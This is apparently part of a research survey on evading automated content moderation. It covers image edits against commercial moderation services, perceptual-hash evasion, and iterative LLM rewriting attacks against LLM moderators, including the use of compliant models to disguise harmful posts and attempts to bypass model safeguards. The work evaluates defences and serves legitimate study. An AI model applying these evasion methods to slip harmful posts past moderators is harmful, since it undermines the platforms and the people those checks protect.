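The comparison of all three services used 1,000 images from a research dataset of pornography. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the service had flagged the original image. Amazon flagged 962 of them, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. The table shows the success rate of each fixed edit as a share of the flagged originals, with the number of images in brackets.

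| Edit | Amazon (of 962) | Google (of 985) | OpenAI (of 912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |

All three services still caught nearly every greyscale picture, so they evidently don't depend much on skin colour. Inversion also swaps light and dark, which seems to have impaired Amazon's service far more than the other two. Alecci and colleagues don't explain the gap. Amazon may have trained its model on few inverted pictures, but it hasn't published enough about the model to tell.

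#### What counts as safe

The columns in the table are not quite comparable because the services return results in different forms. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no decision. Amazon's returns a list of labels, such as "Explicit Nudity", and the researchers treated an image as unsafe if it received any label. Google's rates several categories on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers treated an image as unsafe if any category they considered was rated "likely" or higher.

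An image that falls just below "likely" at Google therefore counts as a full success for the attacker, although a cautious platform might still send it to a reviewer. At Amazon, an edited image counted as a success only if it lost every label, so a platform that acts only on the most explicit labels might let through even more than 44% of the inverted images. The labelling rule therefore probably does not explain Amazon's high rate, but a different rule could easily reverse the order of Google and OpenAI, which are only two percentage points apart on inversion.

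No false-positive rates are reported for the experiment either, and a service that flagged every image would have had an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score.

#### How much damage is allowed

Enough blur or noise will get any picture past a filter by destroying it. To rule this out, Alecci and colleagues used multi-scale structural similarity, a standard measure that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, at several levels of detail. Identical images score 1. The researchers set a minimum score τ and, for each picture and edit, used

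the largest tested strength ε for which similarity(original, edited) ≥ τ

Scattering black and white dots over the flagged images got 46% of them past Amazon, 32% past Google and 30% past OpenAI when τ, which limits how strong the edits can be, was set to 0.6. Lowering τ allowed stronger edits, and more images passed.

Structural similarity only roughly approximates human judgment. An inverted photograph is easy to recognise but would score very badly because its light and dark areas are swapped. The researchers applied no limit to the three fixed edits. They describe the edited images as recognisable and print examples, but report no test with viewers. It is therefore unclear how many of the noisy images would meet the second condition for evasion, which is that people still understand the harmful meaning.

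The researchers also looked for the weakest edit that would change OpenAI's decision, this time with no similarity limit. More than 99% of the flagged pictures got through at some strength of noise, and 86% to 89% at some strength of blur. An attacker could expect a much lower success rate from a single upload, because these percentages include pictures that the edit may have ruined and count a picture as a success if any strength worked. Half of the pictures that got through with noise did so at about 40% of the maximum strength or less.

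#### Differences between types of harm

The researchers ran further tests only on OpenAI's service, because it was free. They took 3,010 images in the sexual, violence and self-harm categories from the UnsafeBench dataset, and the service flagged 704 of them before any editing. Colour inversion got 35% of those past the service, compared with 8% of the pornography. The other two fixed edits got 16% to 17% through, compared with 1% to 4% of the pornography.

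This is probably because pornography is easy for the service to detect, so its scores start far above the threshold and have to drop further before an image passes. The researchers don't report the scores, so this is a guess. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images passed most often on average across the edits, followed by sexual images. Violent images passed least often at most of the similarity limits.

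Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on large general-purpose models doesn't by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this, but don't show whether the newer services are more or less robust than the older classifiers. They didn't test any older classifiers, and only OpenAI has said its service uses a large general-purpose model.

### Overlays and patterns

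People can easily see a dog behind a wire fence because they separate the fence from the dog, but a classifier receives a single grid of numbers in which the two are mixed. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers for this weakness. The team, most of whom worked at Google, describes its alterations as similar to ones that attackers had used against Google's own image-policy classifiers.

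The benchmark has 22 alterations. Some lay icons, text, a colour pattern or a second photograph over the picture. Others shrink the picture and place it inside another scene, scramble or warp parts of it, change its colours, or redraw it in the style of a painting. The pictures are harmless, and the classifier only has to name the main object from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or clock. For each alteration, the researchers looked for the strength that most reduced one classifier's accuracy, then checked 50 example images by eye. If more than two were unrecognisable, they chose a different strength.

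They kept three of the alterations out of training and used them for the main score. To simulate an attacker who tries several methods, they counted a picture as correct only if the classifier named it correctly under all three. This worst-case measure is stricter than an average. If each alteration made a classifier misname 15% of pictures, its average accuracy would be 85%, but its worst-case accuracy could be as low as 55% if the failures were all on different pictures.

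The best of the 38 existing models tested scored about 62%. Some of its errors must be on pictures that people couldn't recognise either. Two unrecognisable pictures in 50 is 4%, so the three alterations together could account for up to 12 percentage points. The researchers combined the predictions of several models and estimated from this that a score above 80% was realistic. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type, but a different design beat the best overall model on 8 of the 22 alterations.

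The researchers then trained models on the other 19 alterations. Even small models became good at recognising pictures altered in those ways, but they improved much less on the three alterations they had not seen. A mid-sized model trained on the 19 still did worse on the unseen three than larger models that had not been trained on any alterations. A platform that adds known evasions to its training data should therefore catch more of the same kind, but may gain little against new kinds.

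Adversarial training, a common defence against gradient attacks, adds gradient-altered images to a model's training data so that it learns to classify them correctly. Stimberg and colleagues found that this made their model worse at recognising the obfuscated pictures. Training on the obfuscations gave no protection against gradient attacks, so a platform that tests for only one of these threats learns little about the other.

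### Meaning split between picture and caption

A picture and a caption can be insulting together even if neither is insulting alone. For example, someone might post a photograph of a rubbish lorry under a classmate's name with the caption "Your lift home is here". The caption would be friendly above a picture of a taxi, and the photograph would be unremarkable in a council notice. If one classifier scores the text and another scores the picture, both will probably give low scores, without anyone having altered either part.

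In 2020 Meta released Hateful Memes, a dataset for testing whether software can interpret a meme's image and caption together. Alecci and colleagues submitted 11,605 of the memes to OpenAI's moderation service as images, with the caption visible in the picture but no separate transcript. The service flagged 1,337 of them, or 11.5%. Inverting the colours of the flagged memes got 21% of them past the service.

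These results are weak evidence of whether the service can interpret memes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text input, so a low flagging rate for image uploads is unsurprising. It presumably flagged memes that looked sexual or violent or suggested self-harm, and those flags may not have depended on the captions. The 11.5% figure also doesn't measure recall, because the researchers didn't use the dataset's labels to separate the hateful memes from the harmless ones.

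Judging whether an image is hateful can also require outside knowledge, such as what a symbol stands for, even when the image has no caption. In UnsafeBench's hateful-image category, GPT-4V missed 14% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones. Q16, an older open classifier, missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both models had missed, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols, including a swastika tattoo. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well recognise more symbols.

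### AI-generated images

Qu and colleagues designed UnsafeBench mainly to test whether classifiers work as well on AI-generated images as on photographs. They collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the labels are uncertain, the results are less precise than they look when reported to three decimal places.

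The table shows F1, the combination of precision and recall, for sexual images.

| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained only on real-world images and MultiHeaded only on AI-generated ones, and each did better on the kind it was trained on. This suggests that AI-generated images are a problem for many older classifiers because they differ from the training data, not because they are inherently harder to classify. GPT-4V's F1 across all categories was similar for both kinds, at 0.712 and 0.707, but in the hate category it was 0.556 for real-world images and 0.254 for AI-generated ones.

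The researchers noticed that many of the AI-generated images the classifiers got wrong looked like paintings or drawings, and many were grids of several smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real-world images that the classifiers had caught and made versions that were increasingly painterly or had more pictures in the grid. Accuracy generally fell as either feature became stronger. After discarding versions whose content had changed, they had only 17 original images and 153 variations, so the test supports the explanation but is too small to establish how large the effect is.

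Most of these misses were not evasions, since the people who made the pictures may never have thought about a classifier. Someone trying to evade a classifier could choose a style it handles badly, just as a spammer words an advertisement to get past a filter.

This weakness seems fairly easy to fix. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their own mix of real and AI-generated images, and it achieved an F1 of 0.844 on images it had not trained on, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. It also kept at least 91% of its correct decisions, on average, under the noise and gradient attacks described above. The researchers did not test it against attacks designed with the retraining in mind.

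### How image matching works

Hash-matching cannot catch a newly generated image, because no database contains it yet. It remains important for known images, and British rules require some services to use it against child sexual abuse material. To evade it, an attacker must change a known image until the software no longer recognises it as a copy.

One of the simplest perceptual hashes shrinks a picture to a small grey grid, then writes a 1 for each cell brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Meta's PDQ is more elaborate. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021), it measures the broad patterns of light and dark, discards the fine detail, and produces a code of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two codes, the software counts the positions where they differ. The 16-digit codes below are invented.

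| Picture | Code | Distance from the banned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 1100 1000 0011 0111 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph | 1101 0100 0010 1011 | 4 |
| Cropped copy | 0110 0110 0011 0111 | 5 |

The platform chooses a match limit T and flags an upload x if its code is within that distance of any code in the database:

smallest distance between h(x) and any h(xᵢ) ≤ T

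With T at 2, the system catches only the recompressed copy. The platform would have to raise T to 5 to catch the cropped copy, but the system would then also flag the unrelated photograph. Cropping moved everything in the picture to a different cell, so the cropped copy's code differs from the original's more than the codes of some unrelated pictures do.

Longer codes make accidental matches rarer but don't eliminate them. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that many normal edits change fewer than 10% of a code's digits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. Different images with closer codes tend to share a simple layout. *MONET* (2026), which describes the creation and deduplication of a large image dataset, gives examples from a 64-digit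 hash. The false matches included images of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. The codes of some unrelated images differed by only one digit.

Jain and colleagues estimated how many images PDQ would wrongly flag at three match limits on a messaging service the size of WhatsApp, where people shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. Assuming a database of 100,000 banned images, the strictest limit would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day, the middle one 130 million and the loosest 1.6 billion.

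False matches also increase with the size of the database, since every upload has more codes to match by accident. If the database has N codes and an innocent image matches each one with probability p, an innocent upload produces N × p false matches on average. If p is one in ten million, a database of 100,000 codes gives 0.01 false matches per upload, or one for every hundred uploads. A database of ten million gives one per upload, so the platform would have to use a much stricter limit and would miss more altered copies.

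### How robust image matching is

The broadest recent comparison of image-matching methods is *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), which comes from a company that works on tracing where images come from. The researchers altered catalogue photographs in many routine ways and searched for the originals among about 99,000 images. They set each method's matching threshold so that unrelated images would match about once in ten million comparisons. PDQ found the original for 49.5% of the altered copies, and the best method, a neural network trained to recognise copies, found it for 75.5%.

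Almost all the methods worked well on images that had been compressed, resized or changed in brightness or colour. The hashes failed mainly on crops and rotations. When the picture was part of a larger image, such as a screenshot, every hash missed it and even the best neural network missed most copies. The overall percentages depend on how many of each alteration the researchers included, so they don't predict the share of altered copies a platform would catch.

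The results also depend on what counts as a different picture. The catalogue contained many near-duplicates, such as the same artwork on cases for different phone models, and the main results treated these as the same item. When Kazempourradi and colleagues treated them as different, they had to tighten the limits for a match so much that both PDQ and the best neural network found only 21% of the altered copies. Platforms have a similar problem with memes that share a template, or with the true and false health headlines in Meta's example.

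#### Deliberate attacks on hashes

Jain and colleagues went beyond the routine alterations used in those tests and searched for small changes that would move a picture's code just past the match limit. They tested PDQ and four other hashes, and more than 99.9% of the altered images avoided a match with their original while keeping their visible content. Loosening the limit made the necessary changes larger but didn't stop the attack. Adding the altered copies to the database would not have helped much either, because repeated attacks on one picture produced codes about as far from each other as from the original.

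The researchers think the weakness may be inherent in perceptual hashing. The hash changes gradually as an image is altered, which makes altered copies recognisable but also lets an attacker measure progress towards the limit.

Madden and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from Jain and colleagues. They attacked 100 images, limited how much each could change, and allowed about 5,000 tries per image. PDQ failed on at most 1% of them. The number of tries probably explains much of the difference. Jain and colleagues' method needed hundreds of hash calculations in each round and, for most images, a few hundred rounds. In another study that Madden and colleagues cite, an attack with a similar limit on visible change got 73% of images past PDQ, but it used up to 8 million tries.

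Their general claim of "notable robustness" is harder to accept, because only the PDQ results clearly support it. In the same experiment, the strongest attack succeeded on 92% of images against PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash, and on 28% against Apple's NeuralHash.

All of these attacks assume the attacker can see the hash of each version of a picture. This is realistic for client-side scanning, where the user's phone calculates the hash before encrypting and sending the picture. Apple proposed such a system in 2021. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reported that NeuralHash was not robust even against attacks that didn't use gradients, and warned that users would always have access to a model on their own device. An ordinary platform calculates the hash on its own servers and shows the user only whether the picture stayed up. These attacks would be much harder there,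 although simple crops and screenshots don't require seeing the hash.

An attacker can also alter an innocent picture until it matches a banned one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checks to guard against false matches. These checks would also help with matches that an attacker causes on purpose, but they would give reviewers more work.

Even if the attacks researchers have tried rarely succeed, a better attack might. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) therefore distinguishes empirical robustness, which is measured against attacks that have been tried, from certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can prevent a match. The guarantee is stronger for changes below that size, but a crop or a new border changes far more pixels than a small limit allows.

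## What changes when the attacker can keep trying?

When a platform blocks a post, its author can alter it and try again. Suppose each try passes with probability p, and the tries are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system blocks 95% of altered posts, each try has a 5% chance of getting through. After twelve tries, the attacker has a 46% chance of having got at least one post through.

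| Chance that one try passes | 3 tries | 12 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 92% |
| 20% | 49% | 93% | over 99.9% |

A harasser who wants one particular message to reach one person benefits a lot from retrying. A spammer benefits less, because retrying a blocked advertisement is no better than sending a different one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, about 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, whether they are retries or new advertisements.

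### Why real tries are not independent

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so reposting it unchanged does not improve the attacker's chances. Slightly different versions also share most of the words that got the first one blocked.

Posts also differ in how easy they are to disguise. Suppose a quarter of posts pass 20% of the time and the rest never pass. The average chance is still 5%, but twelve tries get 93% of the easy quarter through. That is 23% of all posts, half of what the formula gives.

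In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the system's decisions or design. How much this helps depends on what the system reveals. In an invented example, a post contains four suspicious words, and the attacker has two possible replacements for each. Only one of the two lowers the score, and the post passes only if all four choices are right, so a random combination has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. If the system reveals the score, the attacker can test one word at a time and needs at most five tries, rather than the 16 that may be needed when the system reveals only that the post was blocked.

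Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, measured how much an attacker gains from yes-or-no answers alone. They had a language model reword political claims to make automated fact-checking systems misjudge them, with up to ten tries per claim. In one version of the attack, the model kept the same instructions throughout, while in another, a second model revised them after reading all the failed attempts.

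| Fact-checking system | Success with fixed instructions | Success with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 97.02% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words, so almost any rewording defeated it. On the three newer systems, learning from failures added 4 to 10 percentage points. Even that may overstate how much the systems' answers helped, because the second model also received feedback on whether each attempt had kept the claim's meaning. Some of the gain could come from producing fewer invalid rewrites.

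The test used 500 claims, but each system's rates seem to be calculated only from the claims it had judged correctly before rewording. One published rate for Perplexity, 0.23%, is impossible out of 500 claims but equals one in 431, the number Perplexity had judged correctly. The rates also include true claims that the attack made look false.

With revised instructions, the attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four tries, and Bethany and colleagues expect that allowing more than ten would add less than two percentage points. If each try had independently had the same low chance of success, later tries would have added almost as much as early ones. The gains levelled off early, which suggests that some claims were easy for this attacker to disguise and many of the rest were nearly impossible.

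### Twelve rounds against leading language models

Fact-checking is only a small part of moderation. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive attacks on LLM moderators across a broader range of rule-breaking. The team, from Alibaba, collected 5,002 real posts that Chinese platforms had missed until users reported them. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", which means luring users to contact someone outside the platform.

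The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, and attacked each cluster as a unit. The attack starts with general written instructions for disguising text. In each round,

1. a rewriting model applies the current instructions to every post in the cluster;
2. the LLM moderator under test passes or blocks each rewritten post and gives a short reason;
3. a comparison model rates how well the harmful meaning has survived;
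4. a reflection model reads all these results and proposes new instructions, which replace the old ones only if they score better on the same posts.

The score for a set of instructions is the average, over the cluster, of

passed (0 or 1) × preserved meaning (0 to 1)

An attack therefore gains nothing from text that meets only one of the two conditions for evasion, passing moderation and preserving the original meaning. The published success rate counts a rewritten post as a success if it passes and its preserved-meaning score is at least 0.5, which corresponds to 3 on the comparison model's scale of 1 to 5.

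After twelve rounds, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.3% of the posts across seven leading language models. The table compares this with the share of the same posts that each model missed in their original form.

| LLM moderator | Original posts missed | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
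| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Every post had already escaped a real platform's moderation, most likely because of its disguise, so these are unusually hard cases and the "missed" column is not a normal miss rate. The denominator in both columns is all the posts, including those that needed no further disguise.

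The 42-point increase combines the effects of rewriting the posts and revising the rewrites. Jian and colleagues report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so revision contributed, but they give no average for the first rewrite alone.

#### Differences between categories

Averaged over the seven models, the attack succeeded on 91.7% of pornographic posts, 89.8% of gambling and fraud, 82.2% of traffic diversion, 78.0% of spam and 62.5% of abuse. Jian and colleagues suggest that categories with flexible, coded vocabulary are the most vulnerable. A gambling advertisement probably still works however indirect its wording, as long as the customer can work out where to go, whereas an insult may lose its force if the reader has to decode it.

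The ranking differs from one model to another. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 46.8% of abuse posts, the lowest rate among the seven models, but on 97.7% of gambling and fraud posts, the highest. The lowest rate for gambling and fraud was 71.2%, against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A platform that tests only the original posts can miss clusters that are vulnerable to attack. In one cluster of gambling promotions, the seven models caught all the original posts, but the attack then succeeded on an average of 85.7% of them.

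### What the 80% figure depends on

The success rate depends heavily on the comparison model, a language model used to estimate whether people would understand the rewritten posts. To check its estimates, the researchers had people judge 438 rewritten posts that had got past a moderator, taken from the seven leading models and six smaller ones. The comparison model could barely distinguish the posts that people understood from the ones they didn't. People agreed that the harmful meaning remained in 228 of the 272 posts it had counted as successes (84%), and they found the same in 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77%).

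The 80.3% success rate that Jian and colleagues report could be too high or too low. They call it a conservative lower bound because the comparison model rejected many posts that people still found harmful, but it also accepted some that people found harmless. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading models, people would confirm about 67 of the 80.3 percentage points. The rejected posts would add at most another 15, even if all of them had passed moderation. By this estimate, the real rate is between 67% and 82%, so 80.3% is near the top of the range.

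The comparison model also receives the original post alongside the rewritten one, which makes a disguise much easier to decode. A post can be rated 3 for traffic diversion even if its contact details take considerable reasoning to recover. Real readers don't have the original, and many would scroll past rather than work out what the post means. Some of the successes may therefore not count as evasion.

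#### The attacker's own model

Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the rewriting, comparison and reflection, partly because it was less likely than other models to refuse. They then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models in those roles. The success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and to 12.29% with GPT-5.5, which refused, wrote harmless text or added warnings in 79.49% of cases.

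Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original posts, so the attack with Qwen3-32B was little more effective than leaving the posts unchanged, and the one with GPT-5.5 did worse. The comparison model also changed, so stricter judging could explain part of the drop. Still, 73.0% evidently measures one attacker's success against Gemini rather than a fixed property of Gemini. A better or more willing rewriting model might succeed even more often.

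#### The moderator and its feedback

The tests used general language models with a short prompt for each category, not whole platforms. The models received only the text, without account history, user reports or other signals available to a platform. Their prompts instructed them to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, which favours the attacker. A stricter prompt would probably catch more, but the benchmark contains no permitted posts, so it can't measure how many of those a stricter prompt would block. The results may not carry over to other languages, because all the posts are in Chinese, in which writers can disguise words by swapping characters that sound alike or splitting one character into parts.

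The reflection model received the moderator's written reasons, so the attacker learned which clues had exposed the post. Platforms rarely explain a removal in that much detail. The attacker also gets more tries than "twelve rounds" suggests. There are thirteen rounds counting the initial attempt, and a cluster averages about 22 posts, so the attacker sees roughly 280 decisions per cluster.

### How many tries an attack needs

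An attacker with no limit on tries can do even better against conventional classifiers. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied hate campaigns in which a language model writes the messages and software then alters them until they pass. They started with 120 hateful texts that three systems had caught: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open classifier. The best of five attack methods got about 97% of the texts past each system, but it used 207 to 329 queries per text.

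The attacks use most of those queries to find out which words matter, testing one word at a time as in ToxicTrap, so longer texts need more queries. Having a language model paraphrase the whole text took only 11 to 19 queries and succeeded 82% to 94% of the time. But when people checked samples of the paraphrases, only 35% to 44% were still as hateful and aimed at the same group. If that holds for all of them, the real success rate was about 29% to 42%. For the other four methods, 71% to 100% of the samples stayed hateful.

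Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results, but found that the original sample was slightly too easy for the attacks. Six of the 120 texts already passed OpenAI's service unaltered at the threshold used to judge the attacks. On a fresh sample, the attacks' success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average. Success rates were also about 5 points lower against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against its predecessor, but even the weakest attack on the newer model succeeded 67% of the time on the fresh sample.

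As in EvoHarmBench, the attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests. None of the three newest OpenAI models that Becker and colleagues tried produced the hateful texts, even with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced more of them than any other model in the test.

#### Attacks with a limited budget

*HateBench* puts no limit on the number of queries, but notes that an attacker who makes hundreds of tries may reach a posting limit or get blocked. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* estimates that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and allows the attacker 50 queries per text. Its attack method, TREPAT, asks a language model for several rewordings of a passage. It then either submits them whole or splits them into small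 changes and keeps the combinations that most reduce the classifier's confidence.

The 50-try limit matters most for long texts. On news articles averaging about 700 words, an older word-replacement method changed none of a BERT-based classifier's decisions because it used all its tries testing which words mattered before it could replace any. TREPAT's whole rewordings changed 30% of the decisions on the same articles, and 64% on short factual claims with their supporting evidence. These figures count changes in both directions, as the earlier BODEGA results do.

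Averaged across tasks, TREPAT beat the older methods at every budget from 10 to 100 tries. At 250 tries, a method designed for unlimited tries did best. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the budget, and a system that resists 50 tries from the best unlimited-budget attack may not resist an attack designed for 50 tries.

TREPAT is still unrealistic in one way, as its creators acknowledge, because it uses the classifier's score for every version, which users of a live platform normally can't see. Bethany and colleagues withheld the scores and cut the budget to ten. Their attack had lower success rates on the three newer systems, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the missing scores.

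### Practising somewhere else

An attacker can make fewer attempts on the live system by working on a copy. Shen and colleagues sent each of the three systems a set of texts, recorded its answers, and trained a small model to reproduce them. The copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 96% of new texts of the same kind. The researchers then altered the hateful texts, using a few hundred queries to the copy, until it accepted them, and submitted the result to the real system once.

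Between 21% and 51% of the texts passed on that single live try, depending on the target, the copy and the method. This is far below the 97% for direct attacks, but it may be enough for someone running a campaign, who has many texts and doesn't need all of them to pass.

The single try does not include the queries needed to train the copy. The target first had to judge about 5,800 training texts. With only 100, the attack's success rate against TweetHate fell from 50% to 23%. If a platform uses a commercial moderation service, an attacker can collect these judgments from the service without posting anything on the platform. To copy a platform's private classifier, the attacker would have to post thousands of texts there, including many hateful ones, and the platform would probably notice.

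A different language model can also serve as the practice target. Jian and colleagues took rewritten posts developed against one of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% on the model they were developed against. The three models had missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, so a good part of the gain from rewriting carried over. An attacker could therefore make progress before submitting anything to the live system.

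### What a platform's limits do to the budget

Rate limits slow an attack. In the original HateBench tests, the strongest attack on Perspective needed 329 queries and about 38 seconds per text. Becker and colleagues kept to Perspective's free allowance of one request per second, at which 329 queries take five and a half minutes. At 10 to 100 posts a day on a social network, one account would need between three days and a month to make that many tries, but an attack that needed only ten tries would fit into a day.

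Attackers get less useful feedback when a platform decides slowly. If a platform takes six hours to remove a post, an attacker who waits for each result needs three days for twelve tries. Submitting all twelve versions at once is faster, but the attacker then can't use one version's failure to improve the next. The attacker is retrying blindly, like the attack with fixed instructions in Bethany and colleagues' test. The drawback for the platform is that rule-breaking posts stay up during the delay, unless it hides them until it has decided.

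Account bans affect the arithmetic more directly. Suppose each try passes with probability p, and after each failure the platform bans the account with probability b. The attacker keeps going until either a post passes or the account is gone. The probability that a post passes first is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 5% and b at one in three, this is 14%, compared with 46% for twelve tries with no risk of a ban. If the attacker has ten accounts and the platform can't link them, the chance rises to 77%. Bans are therefore much more effective if the platform can link accounts, or if new ones are expensive to create. Bans also affect people whose posts the system has wrongly removed, so a platform can't safely raise b very far.

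Limiting the number of tries protects less against patterns that attackers can reuse. EvoHarmBench's instructions apply to a whole cluster of posts. Developing them takes roughly 280 decisions, or about 13 per post, and further posts of the same kind might need only one each. Attackers who share what they learn can spread the initial decisions over even more posts.

Such a pattern remains useful only until the system changes. EvoHarmBench keeps the moderator fixed for all twelve rounds, but a platform can learn from failures too. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, and the researchers trained a new classifier on the successful ones. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one.

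## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Some defences clean up a post before the classifier scores it. Others change the classifier or add evidence from outside the post. None of them addresses every kind of evasion, and most make moderation slower, more expensive or more likely to flag permitted posts.

### Normalising characters

The defence that takes the fewest resources replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones before scoring. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as characters that look alike but have different numbers. The Latin and Cyrillic letters for "a" are an example.

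Unicode's normalisation procedures merge characters that the standard treats as equivalent, such as an accented letter and the same letter followed by a separate accent. They don't merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which Unicode treats as different letters. The software in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore first uses a table to replace look-alikes, then simplifies typography such as curly quotes, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. These steps add almost no computing time. The system detects AI-written text rather than rule-breaking posts, but disguised characters cause the same problem in both tasks.

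Normalising text only when the model was in use worked better than also normalising it during training. The training data contained disguised text, and cleaning it removed the examples the model could have learned from.

Rusert and colleagues found that normalisation can repair most of the damage from look-alikes. It does nothing, however, about words that are already spelled correctly. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and examined a sample of the hateful texts they missed. Spelling variations accounted for at most 3% of each service's sampled misses, while indirectly expressed hate accounted for 19% to 28%. Most of these texts were not written to evade a filter, and spelling would probably matter more in texts that were.

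Normalisation can also damage ordinary text. In many languages, removing accents can turn one word into another, and replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would scramble Russian. A platform with users in many countries needs different rules for different languages.

### Reading text as a picture

A platform can render text as an image and have a model read that, instead of keeping a list of look-alike characters. *MIXAR* (2026) compared image-based models with token-based ones on general language tasks. When the researchers swapped letters for look-alikes at a rate of 10%, the image-based models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, while the token-based models kept 26% to 56%.

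Drawing text as images takes extra computation. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reduces this by drawing every token in the vocabulary once and storing the images, so the model only has to look them up.

This defence can also be evaded. *When Vision Fails* (2023) fooled models that read text as images, including a toxicity classifier, by adding small accent-like marks that changed the pixels but left the text understandable to people. Stripping the marks before drawing the text should stop this, but would do the same harm to languages that use accents.

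After recognising the characters, a model must still work out the intended phrase and judge whether it is harmful. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 language models, some of which accept images, on Chinese text with visually altered characters, and found errors at all three steps. Drawing the text as an image mainly helps with recognising the characters. In principle, it could also help against the layout attack of Yang and colleagues, because the image would include the emphasis that guides a reader's eye.

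### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by teaching it with altered examples. Its objective is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

x is a training text, y is its correct label, and A(x) is the set of altered versions that keep its meaning. L is the loss, as in the gradient attacks on images, and f_θ(x′) is the model's output for an altered text x′. The inner maximum is the loss from the attacker's best alteration, and the outer minimum means that the developer chooses the parameters θ that make this loss as small as possible. Developers can't check every possible alteration, so in practice they run an attack program and add its output to the training data.

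Bespalov and colleagues retrained their tweet model on adversarial examples, then attacked it again. Before retraining, their ToxicTrap attack succeeded on about 72% of the toxic tweets that the model detected. Training on ToxicTrap's output cut this to between 11% and 22%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered tweets. Training on the output of five other attacks cut it to between 6% and 8%, even though the training data included no ToxicTrap examples. But average recall across the model's three classes (harmless, offensive and hateful) fell from 71% to 64%.

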